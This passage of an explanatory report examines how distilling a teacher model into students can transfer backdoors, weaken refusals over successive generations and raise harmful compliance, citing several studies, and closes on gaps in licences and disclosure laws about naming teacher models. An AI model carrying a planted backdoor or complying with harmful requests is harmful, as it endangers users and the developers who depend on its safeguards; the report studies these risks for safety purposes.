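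Training on a teacher's probabilities also transfers more of its broad faults than training on its text when the models share a starting point, as Askin and colleagues found in all three of their models. There is less evidence from unrelated students. In *Imprinting*, the Qwen3 teachers influenced Granite less when they scored its answers than when they supplied text.

The same access can help a developer who has a safe teacher. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, students kept more of their refusals through later maths training when SafeLM had scored their replies to safety prompts. A student trained only on harmless instructions has few chances to learn the teacher's refusals, and its own refusals may weaken.

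A company that distils its own larger model into a smaller one knows how it trained the teacher and can reuse its safety data. An outsider therefore has fewer opportunities to plant a backdoor. Poisoned web pages could still reach both models through shared training data, and the small model might then acquire the backdoor without distillation. If only the teacher has the backdoor, training the student on the teacher's output probabilities can pass it on, as happened with Mansurov and colleagues' smaller students.

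Models from one maker often share training data and a vocabulary, and sometimes the maker creates the small model by pruning the large one. Broad traits should pass more easily under those conditions, though no experiment here compares a maker's own student with an outsider's with everything else equal. Budathoki and colleagues used larger and smaller models from the same families, and the student models lost refusals when the training data consisted of harmless instructions. Sharing a maker therefore doesn't automatically protect the student, but the maker can more easily include good refusals in the data and repeat the original safety training.

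### When a student becomes the next teacher

If the US agencies are right about R1, its students are already second-generation copies. The 70B student has since generated the answers in SafeChain, a dataset that other developers can use for safety training. A Qwen3 model complied with harmful requests more often after Lee and colleagues trained it on SafeChain, so a teacher model's behavior may spread even through data meant to improve safety.

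Konig and colleagues' single-generation results allow a rough estimate of how weakened refusals would change in a chain where each student teaches the next. In Qwen2.5, a teacher that answered 92% of harmful requests produced a student that answered 60%, a teacher at 59% produced a student at 25%, and a teacher at 23% produced one at 12%. The control student answered 6%. Over three generations, harmful compliance might therefore fall from 92% to 60%, then 25%, then about 12%. In Llama 2, harmful compliance would nearly disappear in two generations, because the worst teacher produced a student at 33% and even a teacher at 45% produced one at only 5%.

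This estimate assumes that every student starts as a fresh copy of the original chat model. It also relies on an assumption the researchers did not test, that a distilled student passes on its habits as strongly as a teacher whose activations they altered.

Faults can accumulate when each student is also the starting model for the next round. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this in a model that repeatedly learned from its own previous version. At its worst, the model complied with nearly every harmful request in SORRY-Bench. The experiment used only one model and a small set of harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how faults build up in a chain of different companies' models. In such a chain, faults should accumulate less if developers start each student from a clean model instead of fine-tuning the previous one.

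### Disclosing teachers and training data

To judge these risks, a user needs to know the student's starting model, its teacher, the kind of distillation and any safety training that followed. DeepSeek's model card for the R1 students names the teacher and the starting models, but Zhang and colleagues and NVIDIA listed different starting models for some of them. A company that copies a closed model against its provider's terms has a reason to disclose less.

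Licences differ on whether developers must name the teacher model. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute the new model, its name must start with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows distillation without requiring developers to name R1.

Disclosure laws also leave gaps. California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for that summary includes a field for the models that generated any synthetic data. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's small model often has no such duty, because the Commission's guidelines generally apply it only when the new training uses more than a third of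 the computing power used to train the original.
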